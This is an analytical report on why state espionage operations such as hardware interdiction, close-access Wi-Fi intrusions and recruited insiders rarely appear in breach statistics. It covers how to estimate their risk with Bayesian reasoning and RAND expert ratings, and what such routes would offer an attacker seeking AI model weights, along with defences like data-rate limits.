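Breach notification laws mostly protect personal data. A company that loses designs or research may have no duty to tell anyone, unless a contract or the rules for listed companies require it. Verizon's researchers say that a "culture of secrecy" still surrounds incidents and often leaves them without specific details.

North Korea's IT workers, for example, are hard to count because companies do not have to announce that they have hired one by mistake. Verizon's researchers instead counted about 15,000 possibly stolen identities. They thought that a typical worker used three to five at a time, which suggests a few thousand workers, but they stress that the estimate is very uncertain.

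A recruited employee may never appear in the statistics, depending on who handles the discovery. If managers treat it as a disciplinary matter, they may dismiss the employee quietly, and no security firm or police force hears about it. If they call in an incident response firm that supplies data to Verizon, the case may enter Verizon's data, classified as misuse. If the security service becomes involved, it becomes a counterintelligence case.

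In a counterintelligence case, the service wants to know what the foreign officer is after and who else works for him, and publicity would end the inquiry. In the GE Aviation case, the FBI left David Zheng in contact with Xu Yanjun for months after Zheng agreed to cooperate. An operation controlled this way may never produce a breach in Verizon's sense, because the investigators decide what the source hands over. The public heard about Xu because he travelled to Belgium, where police could arrest him. If he had stayed in China, the FBI might have preferred to keep the case secret.

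Verizon acknowledges that classified breaches are less likely to enter its collection than publicly disclosed ones. But its contributors include the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at American defence contractors, so the collection may contain a few cases from those contractors. The list of contributors does not show what the agency supplied.

### Filed under another name

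A case can pass every other filter and still be hidden in the statistics by how the compilers label it. VERIS, the coding scheme Verizon uses, has seven kinds of action: hacking, malware, social (deceiving or pressuring people), misuse, physical, error and environmental. The physical category covers deliberate threats that involve "proximity, possession or force", so a reader might expect it to include the GRU's antenna.

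The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre run by MITRE, has mapped VERIS to the techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attacker methods. The mapping classes intrusion through a Wi-Fi network as hacking, with the route marked "Other". It classes plugging a device into a computer or network as hacking by physical access, with hardware tampering as one of the effects. These choices are reasonable, since the intruder does go on to hack something, but a reader who checked only the physical category for close-access operations would miss both.

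Breaches by recruited employees usually fall under misuse, which VERIS defines as using an employer's resources or privileges contrary to their intended purpose. In Verizon's 2026 figures, 60 per cent of misuse breaches had convenience as a motive, for example an employee emailing files home to work on them. Another 33 per cent had a financial motive. If an engineer sells secrets to an intelligence officer for cash, anyone who records the breach without knowing about the officer will list only a financial motive.

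VERIS allows a compiler to record an outside attacker and a second motive for the same breach, but only 1 per cent of the misuse breaches, fewer than a dozen, involved more than one kind of attacker. Much of the detail is missing, and Verizon's breakdown of misuse by the insider's job uses data from only 89 of the 766 breaches. The share of misuse also depends on who sends in data. It was nearly 8 per cent in the 2024 edition and has since fallen by more than half, which Verizon attributes partly to changes among its contributors and in how well they can detect malicious insiders.

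The theft of a device counts as a breach only if somebody confirms that its data was exposed. Verizon recorded 525 incidents of lost and stolen assets, of which 17 per cent counted as breaches, compared with 82 per cent in the previous edition of its report. Verizon suggests that victims often could not tell whether anyone had looked at the data. If an intelligence officer copied a laptop's data in a hotel room and put the laptop back, the owner would not even have a missing device to report.

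Interdiction also fits the scheme badly. Verizon found that third parties played a part in 48 per cent of breaches and describes three typical cases: a flaw or back door in a supplier's software, a supplier that stores the victim's data, and a supplier whose connection or passwords lead into the victim's network. A server altered between the factory and the buyer matches none of these, because the supplier may be secure and have done nothing wrong.

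### Three examples in ATT&CK

ATT&CK lists the groups and campaigns publicly documented as having used each technique. The three techniques most similar to close access and interdiction have three examples in total.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Hardware Additions* (2018) covers devices that an attacker connects to a victim's systems. MITRE notes that many penetration testers use such devices to gain initial access, but that public references to real attackers doing so are scarce. Its one example is the group DarkVishnya, which connected small computers and a keystroke-injecting USB device inside victims' premises. According to the security company Glexia, the group attacked financial institutions in Eastern Europe for money in 2017 and 2018, so the example involves criminals rather than a state.

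MITRE ATT&CK's *Wi-Fi Networks* (2025) lists two examples, both involving APT28, the GRU group behind the Nearest Neighbor attack. MITRE created the entry in February 2025, more than six years after American prosecutors described the GRU's hotel operations in detail. Before the entry existed, analysts had no exact category in the catalogue for such intrusions.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020), on altered hardware, has no examples. The catalogue's general entry on supply chains does list "shipment interdiction" as a method, as reproduced in the security firm Y-Security's *T1195 Supply Chain Compromise*. MITRE builds its examples mostly from reports by security companies and governments about attacks that somebody investigated. The NSA's account of the shipment to Syria has been public since 2014, but it is a leaked article by the attackers themselves, which is an unusual source,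 and nobody appears to have entered it.

This empty entry is the clearest evidence that coding matters. At least one hardware interdiction against a named target took place, but the most widely used catalogue of attacker methods omits it. Analysts who plan defences from the catalogue's examples would give the technique no weight.

### How the known cases came to light

The table sets out 12 of the operations described above, with the time from their start to the first substantial public account.

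| Operation | What brought it to light | Time until public |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and BND ownership of Crypto AG | Leak of internal histories | 1970 to 2020, 50 years |
| Ana Montes, spying for Cuba | Intelligence about an unnamed agent, then arrest | 1985 to 2001, 16 years |
| Bug in the Great Seal, Moscow | Chance: a British radio operator overheard it, and a search followed | 1945 to 1960, 15 years |
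| Agent who got Stuxnet into Natanz | Unnamed sources told journalists | 2007 to 2019, 12 years |
| Bugging of East Timor's cabinet room | A participant objected | 2004 to 2013, 9 years |
| Altered equipment for Syria's telephone company | Leak of an internal article | 2010 or earlier to 2014, at least 4 years |
| Saudi source at Twitter | Reportedly a warning from Western intelligence | 2015 to 2018, about 3 years |
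| Nearest Neighbor attack, Washington | Investigation by a security company | February 2022 to November 2024, 33 months |
| Hotel Wi-Fi operation, Lausanne | Equipment that the Dutch seized in The Hague | September 2016 to October 2018, 25 months |
| Xu Yanjun's approach to GE Aviation | FBI investigation, then arrest | March 2017 to October 2018, 19 months |
| Attempt on the OPCW, The Hague | Dutch military intelligence stopped it | April to October 2018, 6 months |
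| Teenagers with a Wi-Fi sniffer, The Hague | Tip from Dutch intelligence, then arrest | August to September 2025, under 2 months |

Of the 12 operations, only the Nearest Neighbor attack became public through a security company, the kind of organisation that supplies much of Verizon's data and all of Mandiant's. Government services uncovered about half of the others. The rest came out because an insider leaked documents or talked, or by luck. If the same proportions hold more widely, breach collections rely on the wrong sources to find such operations, but 12 cases known mainly because they were dramatic cannot establish a rate.

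These delays can also keep an operation out of annual statistics. Verizon published its 2026 edition in May, so its contributors had between seven and 18 months to learn of an incident and pass it on. Of the 12 operations, only the two in The Hague became public that quickly. A contributor can report a case before it becomes public, and Verizon adds older cases to its trend charts. But an operation that surfaces four or nine years later is missing from the edition people used when deciding how to protect themselves.

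The delays in the table are probably shorter than the true average, because the table cannot include operations that are still secret. The known careers of spies are probably shorter than the true average for the same reason.

### Research on reporting bias

Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay studied some of these distortions in *A tale of two cybers* (2020), which compared security companies' public reports with those of independent research centres and followed three operations against civil society groups. The paper argues that companies investigate only some threats and publish on only some of what they see. They favour sophisticated attackers and prominent victims, and largely leave out charities and activists, who cannot pay for expensive protection. The paper also argues that the reports serve as much to advertise the companies as to provide intelligence.

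Their finding concerns victims, not methods, so it bears only indirectly on close access. A security company that discovered a state's implant in a delivered server would have a striking story to publish, as Volexity did with the attack that came through its client's neighbours. Companies are therefore less likely to be withholding many such discoveries, except where a client insists on silence. However, the GRU's travelling teams targeted anti-doping bodies and an ethics centre, which are not the customers that drive commercial reporting. If states often use these methods against small organisations, commercial reporting would be especially likely to miss such operations.

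Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to the 2026 edition of Verizon's report, warns that although ransomware appeared in 48 per cent of breaches, this does not mean that any organisation has a 48 per cent chance of suffering it. The figure covers only successful attacks that the victim noticed and somebody reported, so it leaves out attacks that failed or went unnoticed. By the same logic, the few dozen insider spying cases among 22,000 breaches do not mean that an employer's risk from spies is a fraction of 1 per cent.

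### Are the operations simply rare?

A simpler explanation for the short record is that states rarely carry out these operations. They cost more than remote hacking, are harder to scale and can expose the officers involved, as happened to GRU officers in The Hague.

Simpler methods also still work against many organisations, which gives attackers little reason to intercept their hardware deliveries. The US government keeps a list of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit. According to Verizon, organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of them in 2025, and the median time to do so was 43 days. In one set of organisations, 37 per cent had an administrator's cloud account without multi-factor authentication. In 16 per cent of another set, an intruder who started with an ordinary account had at least an 80 per cent chance of taking over a key administrator's account or system.

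Spies tend to use remote access when it is enough. At least four groups exploited a flaw in SAP's business software in early 2025 before a patch existed, and Mandiant suspects that several Chinese espionage groups were among those that exploited it later. In another operation, intruders whom Mandiant tentatively links to a Chinese group hacked an online software provider and used its access to enter an American government body and an American legal organisation, looking for files on national security and international trade. Even the NSA and the GRU, which had close-access teams, seem to have done the same.

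Criminals seem to rarely rob companies by breaking into offices to attach devices. Victims of theft usually notice the loss, so if the method were common, many cases would be known, yet the Sumitomo Mitsui gang and DarkVishnya remain unusual examples. The method's rarity among criminals is only limited evidence about how often states use it, because criminals can choose the easiest victim, while a state may want something that a single organisation has.

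Rarity is a weaker explanation for the shortage of human intelligence cases in breach statistics. MI5 counted more than 20,000 covert online approaches by Chinese spies in Britain, and the North Korean workers probably number in the thousands. With so much activity, much of the reason breach collections contain only a handful of insider spying cases must be that others are undetected, undisclosed or classified as something else. However, most approaches may come to nothing.

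The evidence on interdiction and close-access operations is more balanced. The NSA had staff, secrecy rules and a workshop for them, so it must have carried some out. But the known targets are mostly governments, telephone networks and international bodies, and the agencies may have used the same resources against private companies only occasionally.

These operations could also be both rare and poorly recorded. In the invented example, 100 operations with a 2.25 per cent chance of being recorded leave about 2 records, and so do 5 operations with a 45 per cent chance. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the breach statistics.

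The average over all victims also obscures how attackers treat careful organisations. If an organisation repairs its software promptly and protects every account, an attacker who still wants what it holds must either give up or try something harder. Breach statistics come mainly from organisations whose ordinary defences failed, so they contain little about what attackers do when those defences hold.

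## Estimating capabilities that are rarely observed

A company that worries about an attack from a parked car, an altered server or a planted employee needs to know whether a foreign state can mount such an operation, how often it does so, and how likely it is to do so against that company. The answers can differ widely, and much of the confusion about rare operations comes from using evidence about one of these questions to answer another.

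### Capability, frequency and likelihood

One well-documented case can prove capability. The NSA manager's account of the Syrian shipment shows that the agency could intercept and alter network equipment in 2010, and the Lausanne operation shows that the GRU could enter a foreign network through hotel Wi-Fi. The absence of known cases is much weaker evidence that a state lacks a capability, because the state can hide it or keep it in reserve.

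Estimating how often these operations occur requires a count of the operations and a count of the organisations that could have been targets. A famous case provides neither count, even if it is well documented.

The likelihood of an operation against one very valuable target depends on how badly the state wants what the target holds, whether an easier route would work, and how damaging discovery would be. The average risk across all organisations is a poor estimate of that likelihood. Suppose a state carries out 20 close-access operations a year in a country with 200,000 sizeable organisations, an average yearly risk of 0.01 per cent. If half of the operations go to the 50 targets the state wants most, each of those faces a yearly risk of about 20 per cent, 2,000 times the average. These numbers are invented, but they show how operations can be rare overall and still pose a serious risk to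 a few organisations.

The best evidence of how states will treat a valuable target is how they have treated similar ones. Natanz had no internet connection, and the states that badly wanted to destroy its centrifuges reportedly sent in an agent. But nobody has a list of the equally valuable sites that states considered and left alone, so known cases make such operations look more likely than they are.

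### What a clean record is worth

Suppose analysts watch n similar organisations for a year and record no close-access operation against any of them. Let p be the yearly chance that one organisation suffers an operation, and let d be the chance that such an operation is recorded. Each organisation then produces a record with probability p × d, and the chance that none does is (1 − p × d)ⁿ.

The highest rate that fits the silence reasonably well is the one at which silence would still happen 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving gives approximately

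p = 3 / (n × d)

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. When d is 1, this is what statisticians call the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article on how to read a trial in which no patient had yet come to harm.

With 100 organisations and perfect recording, the upper bound is 3 per cent a year. If only one operation in 20 leaves a record, the bound rises to 60 per cent. A rate that high is consistent with the clean record, though not necessarily likely. At that recording rate, the analysts would need 2,000 organisations with clean records to bring the bound back to 3 per cent.

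Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, answers a slightly different question. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state ran an operation against it last year, and then finds that nobody recorded one. The new probability is

0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)

The table applies both formulas to several recording probabilities. The last row uses the 2.25 per cent from the invented four-filter example.

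| Recording probability | Upper bound on the yearly rate, 100 organisations | Chance of an operation against one company after a clean year, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 0% |
| 80% | about 4% | about 2% |
| 50% | 6% | about 5% |
| 5% | 60% | about 9.5% |
| 2.25% | no useful bound | about 9.8% |

A year without recorded incidents should substantially lower a company's suspicion of an operation if the chance of recording one is 80 per cent, but it changes almost nothing if the chance is 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, further years without incidents lower the suspicion slowly. If a company initially sees a 10 per cent probability that an operation has been running for ten years, with a 5 per cent chance of exposure in each, ten years without exposure reduce that probability to about 6 per cent.

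Both calculations assume that every organisation faces the same risk, which is false because states choose their targets. Suppose a state attacked the same two of the 100 organisations every year, and each attack had a 5 per cent chance of leaving a record. The true annual rate for those two organisations would be 100 per cent, but in about nine years out of ten there would be no record of any attack.

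The calculations also treat operations as independent. In practice, one decision by a foreign government may lead to operations against a whole industry or against none of it. A hundred companies in the same industry might then provide little more evidence than one.

The chance that an operation leaves a record also depends on the attacker's skill. Suppose half of the company's 10 per cent suspicion concerns clumsy operations, which leave a record 80 per cent of the time, and half concerns careful ones that never do. After a year with no such record, the total falls to about 6 per cent because a clumsy operation has become less likely, but the chance of a careful one rises slightly, from 5 per cent to 5.2.

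Only two of the 12 operations listed in the previous section became public within a year, so an operation is much less likely to be recorded within a year than within a decade. The formulas also assume that every recorded operation took place, which may not be true of Supermicro.

### Estimating the recording probability itself

The estimate depends heavily on d, which nobody has measured. Leaks and seizures sometimes reveal a batch of operations whether or not the victims had noticed them, so a researcher can roughly estimate d by checking how many of those operations were already public.

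The Snowden files described two intercepted shipments, one for Syria's telephone company and one for a classified telephone network, and apparently neither victim had reported the interception. Equipment the Dutch seized in The Hague helped to connect GRU officers with trips to Rio, Lausanne and Kuala Lumpur, which nobody seems to have publicly described as close-access operations before. That makes five operations or attempts with no earlier public record. If d, the chance that an operation enters the public record, were 80 per cent, the chance of all five being missing from it would be about 1 in 3,000. If d were 45 per cent, it would be 5 per cent.

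So for operations of this kind, the probability of being recorded seems likely to be well below half. Five cases are too few to tell whether it is 40 per cent or 2 per cent, and three of them involve the same small group of officers.

Researchers have better estimates for zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2017 RAND study which found that, on average, 6.9 years passed between an exploit developer's discovery of a zero-day and its public disclosure by an outsider. That implies that roughly one in seven became public each year. The calculation required data from people who held the secrets, and no intelligence service has given researchers a list of the people it recruited or the parcels it intercepted.

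### Leaked budgets and operation counts

The US intelligence budget that Snowden leaked in 2013 comes closest to such a list. *U.S. spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, documents show* (Gellman and Nakashima, 2013) reported that nearly three-quarters of the 231 operations were against top-priority targets.

The 231 were offensive operations, which US agencies defined as those meant to manipulate, disrupt or destroy information or computers. The agencies classed spying separately as "exploitation", so the figure is not a count of thefts. RAND cited the number in 2024 as a sign of the scale of state operations, but described the 231 only as "cyber operations". It also described the agencies' millions of planned implants as both physical and digital. Gellman and Nakashima wrote that staff in the field "sometimes" placed hardware implants or modified software by hand,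 often with help from the CIA or clandestine military units, but that implants "much more often" consisted only of software.

Most of the spying took place under a programme called GENIE, which had a budget of $651.7 million. The number of machines with NSA implants rose from 21,252 in 2008 to 68,975 in 2011, but the staff of 1,870 could make full use of only 8,448 of the 2011 total, about 12 per cent. So even remote hacking was short of staff. The agency turned to an automated system to manage implants, but close-access teams have no obvious equivalent.

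The GENIE figures are also a check on RAND's claim that a leading state can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If each operation were as large as the class allows, 100 would take 10,000 people and $1 billion. GENIE had enough staff for about 19 operations of that size and enough money for about 65. But GENIE was only one programme of one American agency, and many OC4 operations are presumably smaller. RAND's number therefore looks possible for the United States, but a state would have to draw on several agencies to reach it.

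It is unclear how much of the money went to close-access work, because the budget defined exploitation as "surreptitious virtual or physical access" and gave one total for both. SecurityWeek reported a separate figure for human intelligence operations, on which the CIA spent some $2.3 billion. That is about three and a half times GENIE's budget. The CIA received $14.7 billion of the $52.6 billion total budget and the NSA $10.8 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Edward Snowden leaks again*.

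Spending on that scale is good evidence that the United States regards recruiting people as a normal activity, but weak evidence about a particular company, since the money also paid for work on terrorists, armies and foreign governments. It doesn't prove success either. Gellman and Miller (2013) reported in *U.S. Spy Network's Successes, Failures and Objectives Detailed in 'Black Budget' Summary* that the same documents showed the agencies still could not give the president critical information on a range of threats.

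No comparable document about Russia or China is public. RAND relied on an FBI director's remark implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and on a defector's estimate of North Korea's spending on hacking. Neither helps estimate capabilities for the other routes.

### Covert tests of guards and buildings

Defenders can avoid the recording problem by staging attacks on themselves, because a tester knows about every attempt, including those the guards missed. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has run such tests for many years.

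In 2000, GAO investigators tried to enter 19 federal sites and two airports by posing as armed police officers with fake badges. They got into all 21. The GAO noted that they could have carried in weapons, explosives or listening devices. In 2009, investigators carried bomb parts past the guards at all ten high-security federal buildings they tried, then assembled the bomb inside. In 2024, guards missed prohibited items, such as a baton or pepper spray, in about half of 27 tests.

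The reasoning behind the rule of three also applies to tests that always succeed. Ten successes in ten tests imply, with the same 95 per cent confidence, a true success rate of at least 74 per cent, and 21 in 21 imply at least 87 per cent. These estimates are much firmer than any available for real close-access operations, although the GAO did not choose the buildings at random.

The tests measure how easily someone can get in once he tries, so they are evidence of capability but not of how many people try. They probably understate what a state could do, since the GAO's investigators used simple disguises and items anyone could buy. But the investigators risked only embarrassment, and a foreign officer who expected prison might turn back. The tests may also overstate how easy it is to enter a data centre, which, unlike a federal office building, need not admit visitors all day.

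Recruitment is much harder to test. An employer can send a stranger to the door with a false badge, but offering its own engineers bribes would damage the trust it depends on. The FBI has sometimes posed as a foreign service to approach people it already suspected. In 2009 an undercover agent pretending to be an Israeli officer got Stewart Nozette, a scientist who had worked on secret government programmes, to sell classified information. The operation showed what one suspect would do, but it can't be used to estimate how many employees in general would accept such an offer.

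### RAND's expert ratings of 2024

When counts and tests are not enough, analysts ask experts. For its 2024 study of model weights, RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at such organisations. Six came from the information security industry and six from government national security work. Only two specialised in insider threats.

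The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights or help a thief reach them, and asked how feasible each would be for the five classes of attacker. They showed experts draft scores, collected objections and held workshops where the experts could debate one another. The final scores are rough averages. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and the researchers encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong.

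A score is an estimate of the chance that one operation succeeds in using the method against an average technology company with only basic security:

- 1 means up to 20 per cent.
- 2 means 20 to 40 per cent.
- 3 means 40 to 60 per cent.
- 4 means 60 to 80 per cent.
- 5 means more than 80 per cent.

A method succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when the attacker needs other methods to finish the theft. The estimate also accounts for whether the attacker would be willing to use the method if necessary. Each score is for the attacker in the class who is most capable with that method.

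The table lists 21 of the 38 methods, including all that need physical access or human sources. The last two rows are ordinary remote methods, included for comparison.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting past physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Pressure on the whole organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
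| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Side channels, such as signals that equipment leaks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Defeating the physical protection of hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reconstructing a model from its answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Deliberate back doors in access control systems | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
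| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Access that the organisation approves | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Suppliers that hold information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Physical access to devices elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Services and equipment the organisation uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
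| Planting portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting software that lacks an available patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

According to RAND's text, eight methods are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. However, RAND's published scores for every method show nine, which are the first nine rows here. Seven of the nine involve physical force, closeness to the equipment, or pressure on people and organisations. A company could reasonably ignore all nine if it defends itself only against criminals, but not if it expects a leading state to attack.

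RAND rated bribery, extortion and portable devices at 4 from OC3 upwards, so a criminal gang could also recruit insiders and plant devices. Interdiction has no row of its own. RAND groups it with hacked online services under the services and equipment an organisation uses, so the high scores in that row can't be attributed to altered hardware.

Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. Candidate placement scores 3 for OC4, so one attempt has around a 50 per cent chance of success. If a service made three independent attempts, at least one would succeed about 88 per cent of the time. A failed attempt may alert the employer, though, which would make the next one harder.

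Some scores are hard to take literally. The 2 for a military takeover implies at least a 20 per cent chance that a leading state would be able and willing to seize a technology company's premises by force if that were needed to get the weights. That estimate might be right for a company on the state's own territory, but it seems far too high for one in a hostile nuclear power. The scale has no separate score for a near-zero chance, because everything from zero to 20 per cent gets a 1.

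### The ratings of 2026

RAND's later study covered algorithmic insights. Its researchers consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who submitted answers separately. Three of the 20 had expertise in human intelligence attacks, three in hardware security and one in supply chain attacks.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked participants for yes-or-no judgements on 44 methods, added up the answers and converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that many experts judged a method feasible, not that it is likely to succeed. If all 20 experts thought a method would work one time in three and counted that as feasible, it would get the top score.

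Workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the top threat. They rated it highly feasible even for amateurs, whereas RAND's 2024 panel gave amateurs a 1 for every human method, including bribery. The change of subject from model weights to insights explains much of the difference. Someone can give away an insight in a conversation at a conference, and the 2026 category includes employees who talk carelessly and people who have left the company. Amateurs can learn from such people without recruiting anyone. The study's ranking is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that states recruit spies inside AI companies.

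The experts thought weak attackers would find software much easier to tamper with than hardware, because an amateur can poison a free component that many developers download.

The experts disagreed most about physical security, and their views tended to follow their professional backgrounds. Some with a background in ordinary computer security doubted that shielded rooms and similar measures were necessary or worth the cost, while those from the intelligence world mostly thought them essential against states. Intelligence veterans may know of cases that the others haven't heard of. They may also overestimate the methods they spent their careers using or fighting. The study can't separate these explanations, but its researchers expected some such effect and used "personal interest" as one of the labels for sorting participants' comments.

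### What ratings can establish

Ratings help order methods by the kind of attacker who can use them. They also bring in knowledge from people who have seen secret cases, which no public dataset can do. RAND included a few methods because several experts said that states had used them, despite the lack of public evidence. RAND's researchers argued that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate advanced methods, and the low recording probability estimated above supports this argument.

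An expert who gives candidate placement a 5 for OC5 is estimating what would happen if a leading state tried it, not how often states try. RAND's experts also agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers, and a published average doesn't show that disagreement. An average of 3 could mean that everyone said 3, or that half said 1 and half said 5.

Nobody can check the scores against results either, because experts on state interdiction almost never find out whether their estimates were right. Weather forecasters can correct their errors because they learn within a day whether it rained.

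RAND disregarded expert claims that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a method was infeasible for a class of attacker that had already used it. This correction could only raise scores. Public cases could not refute a rating that was too high, because the absence of cases is weak evidence that attackers lack a method. RAND's researchers believed that the scores might still be too low, since attackers probably have methods that no expert knows about. The scores could plausibly be too high or too low, and nothing in the ratings shows which error is larger.

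### Threat inflation

Critics of security policy use the term "threat inflation" for exaggerating a danger beyond what a disinterested analysis would support. Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins accused American officials of it in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011). They argued that the officials were warning of catastrophic computer attacks without showing the public any evidence, and compared this with the claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war.

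The charge of unfalsifiability applies with more force to operations that are rarely observed. If incidents are unlikely to be recorded, a year without any on record can't reassure a defender. When a company finds no spy or altered server, people can always attribute that to a skilful spy or a subtle alteration. The people who call the threat serious often work for agencies, security firms or research institutes that benefit from concern about it, and their best evidence is secret. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing $1 trillion justifies spending $1 million a year, and assuming a larger loss can justify any larger budget. An argument that fits every possible observation can't be a good reason for any particular spending.

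One historical case supports the critics. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, told a congressional committee that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was the most ominous sign, because it suggested they were waiting to strike together. The government interned about 120,000 people. A federal commission later found no documented act of espionage or sabotage by any Japanese American on the West Coast.

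Warren's conclusion does not follow from his own premises. A clean record can make a well-hidden plot more likely relative to a clumsy one, as in the calculation above, but it must also lower the total probability of a plot. If incidents are unlikely to be recorded, a clean record justifies staying about as worried as before, but not becoming more worried.

The starting probability still needs a justification, and evidence can lower it as well as raise it. It should be small if the state has no use for what the company holds, has never treated similar targets this way, or could get the same thing with a phishing email. Staffing also limits the probability, because a state that can mount 100 serious operations a year can't mount them against 10,000 companies.

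Dismissing hidden threats has also proved to be a mistake. In the Venona project, American codebreakers later read part of the Soviet intelligence traffic of the 1940s. The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr counted 349 people in the United States who, according to the messages, had secret relationships with Soviet intelligence. Analysts could match only about half of them to real names, and prosecutors charged very few. Meanwhile, Senator Joseph McCarthy was accusing many people who had nothing to do with Soviet intelligence. The public's picture of the threat was both exaggerated and incomplete.

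The critics are right that anyone making a claim about hidden operations should say what finding would make it less likely. Defenders can often look for such a finding. If a company took apart 100 randomly chosen servers from its deliveries, using a method that would catch 90 per cent of alterations, and found nothing, it could conclude that no more than about 3 per cent of its servers were altered. Finding nothing is informative here because the search raised the probability that tampering would be recorded. The result would do more to rule out a supplier that tampers with everything it sells than to rule out interdiction, since 3 per cent of a delivery of 10,000 servers is still 300 machines.

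## What each route could give an attacker who wants model weights

A search of 100 servers can miss an altered machine, but that machine helps an attacker only if valuable data can leave through it. Model weights are hard to get out because they are so large. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight. A hidden link carrying one megabit per second would take about 93 days to move that much data, while a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 13 minutes.

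An encryption key, the secret number that unlocks encrypted data, is often only 256 bits long, so it would leak in about four minutes at one bit per second. The speeds in the table are illustrations, not measurements of real devices.

| Speed of the link | 256-bit key | Page of notes or code (3,000 characters) | Terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | Under 7 hours | 250,000 years |
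| 1 kilobit per second | Under a second | 24 seconds | 250 years |
| 1 megabit per second | Under a millisecond | Under a tenth of a second | 93 days |
| 10 gigabits per second | Almost instant | Almost instant | 13 minutes |

Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter, at which many models still work well, would cut the 93 days to about 46. But a terabyte is some 30 billion times the size of a key, so compression barely reduces the difference in size. A slow theft also gives defenders months to notice it, and the developer may replace the model before the theft is complete, leaving the thief with pieces of two versions.

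### Keys, passwords and research ideas

Covert devices are therefore better suited to stealing keys and passwords than weights. A thief with a key still needs a copy of the encrypted weights. A password can be more useful, because if the company's network accepts it from outside, the thief can log in from abroad and copy the weights over the company's own fast connection. The GRU divided the work this way in its Lausanne operation.

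Research ideas are also small enough to remember, so a thief may not need a device to get them. In *Security*, a conference talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that an algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code, which makes it much harder to secure than weights. An employee can explain an idea over dinner or take it to a new job. Encryption protects a file describing the idea but not the employee's memory of it, so people are the most likely source of a leak.

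### Limiting how fast data can leave

Model weights are large, so defenders can make them harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves the place that holds them. The most detailed public plan for doing so is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a preliminary draft for the SL5 Task Force. Version 0.1 concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. The task force aims to make security level 5 possible for American AI companies. Its participants include people from AI companies, data centre operators, chip providers and government, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

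Under the draft, a developer keeps its most sensitive weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas within a network that has no outside connection. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so even an undetected intruder who has taken over the software inside can't exceed the limit. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives with physical safeguards.

Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the exact limit. To make a terabyte take at least a year to send, the limit would have to be about 250 kilobits per second. At four characters per token, that allows about 8,000 tokens per second, enough for roughly 160 people to receive answers at 50 tokens per second each. A research group could probably work within this limit, but a public service with millions of users could not. The draft's main case is a company whose models do much of its AI research, so that their value comes increasingly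 from internal use. The draft suggests saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

A limit on each enclave's outbound data rate is weaker if the company keeps copies of the weights in several places. An attacker inside four enclaves could take a quarter of the weights from each and finish in three months. The limit also does little to protect small secrets. At 250 kilobits per second, a key gets out in a millisecond and a page of notes in a tenth of a second.

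### Altered equipment in a data centre

An intercepted server or network switch would carry an implant past the building's walls and the network's outer defences. The implant might capture passwords and keys or watch network traffic. In the worst case it would control the whole machine.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a white paper from the largest maker of AI chips, describes a small second computer in many servers that lets technicians manage the machine remotely. It has its own memory and network connection, and it can reach almost everything in the server. Nertney and Mandakolathur warn that the effects can be catastrophic if the wrong person gains access to it. When NVIDIA's GPUs (the chips that run AI models) operate in a protected mode, they block this computer's paths to a customer's data.

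Besides the usual hazards of an interdiction, such as firmware updates, the attacker has to deal with the size of the weights. A terabyte of weights doesn't fit in the memory of one current GPU, so an implant that can read only one chip would get only part of the model. The attacker must also get the data out of the building, through the company's network or by radio.

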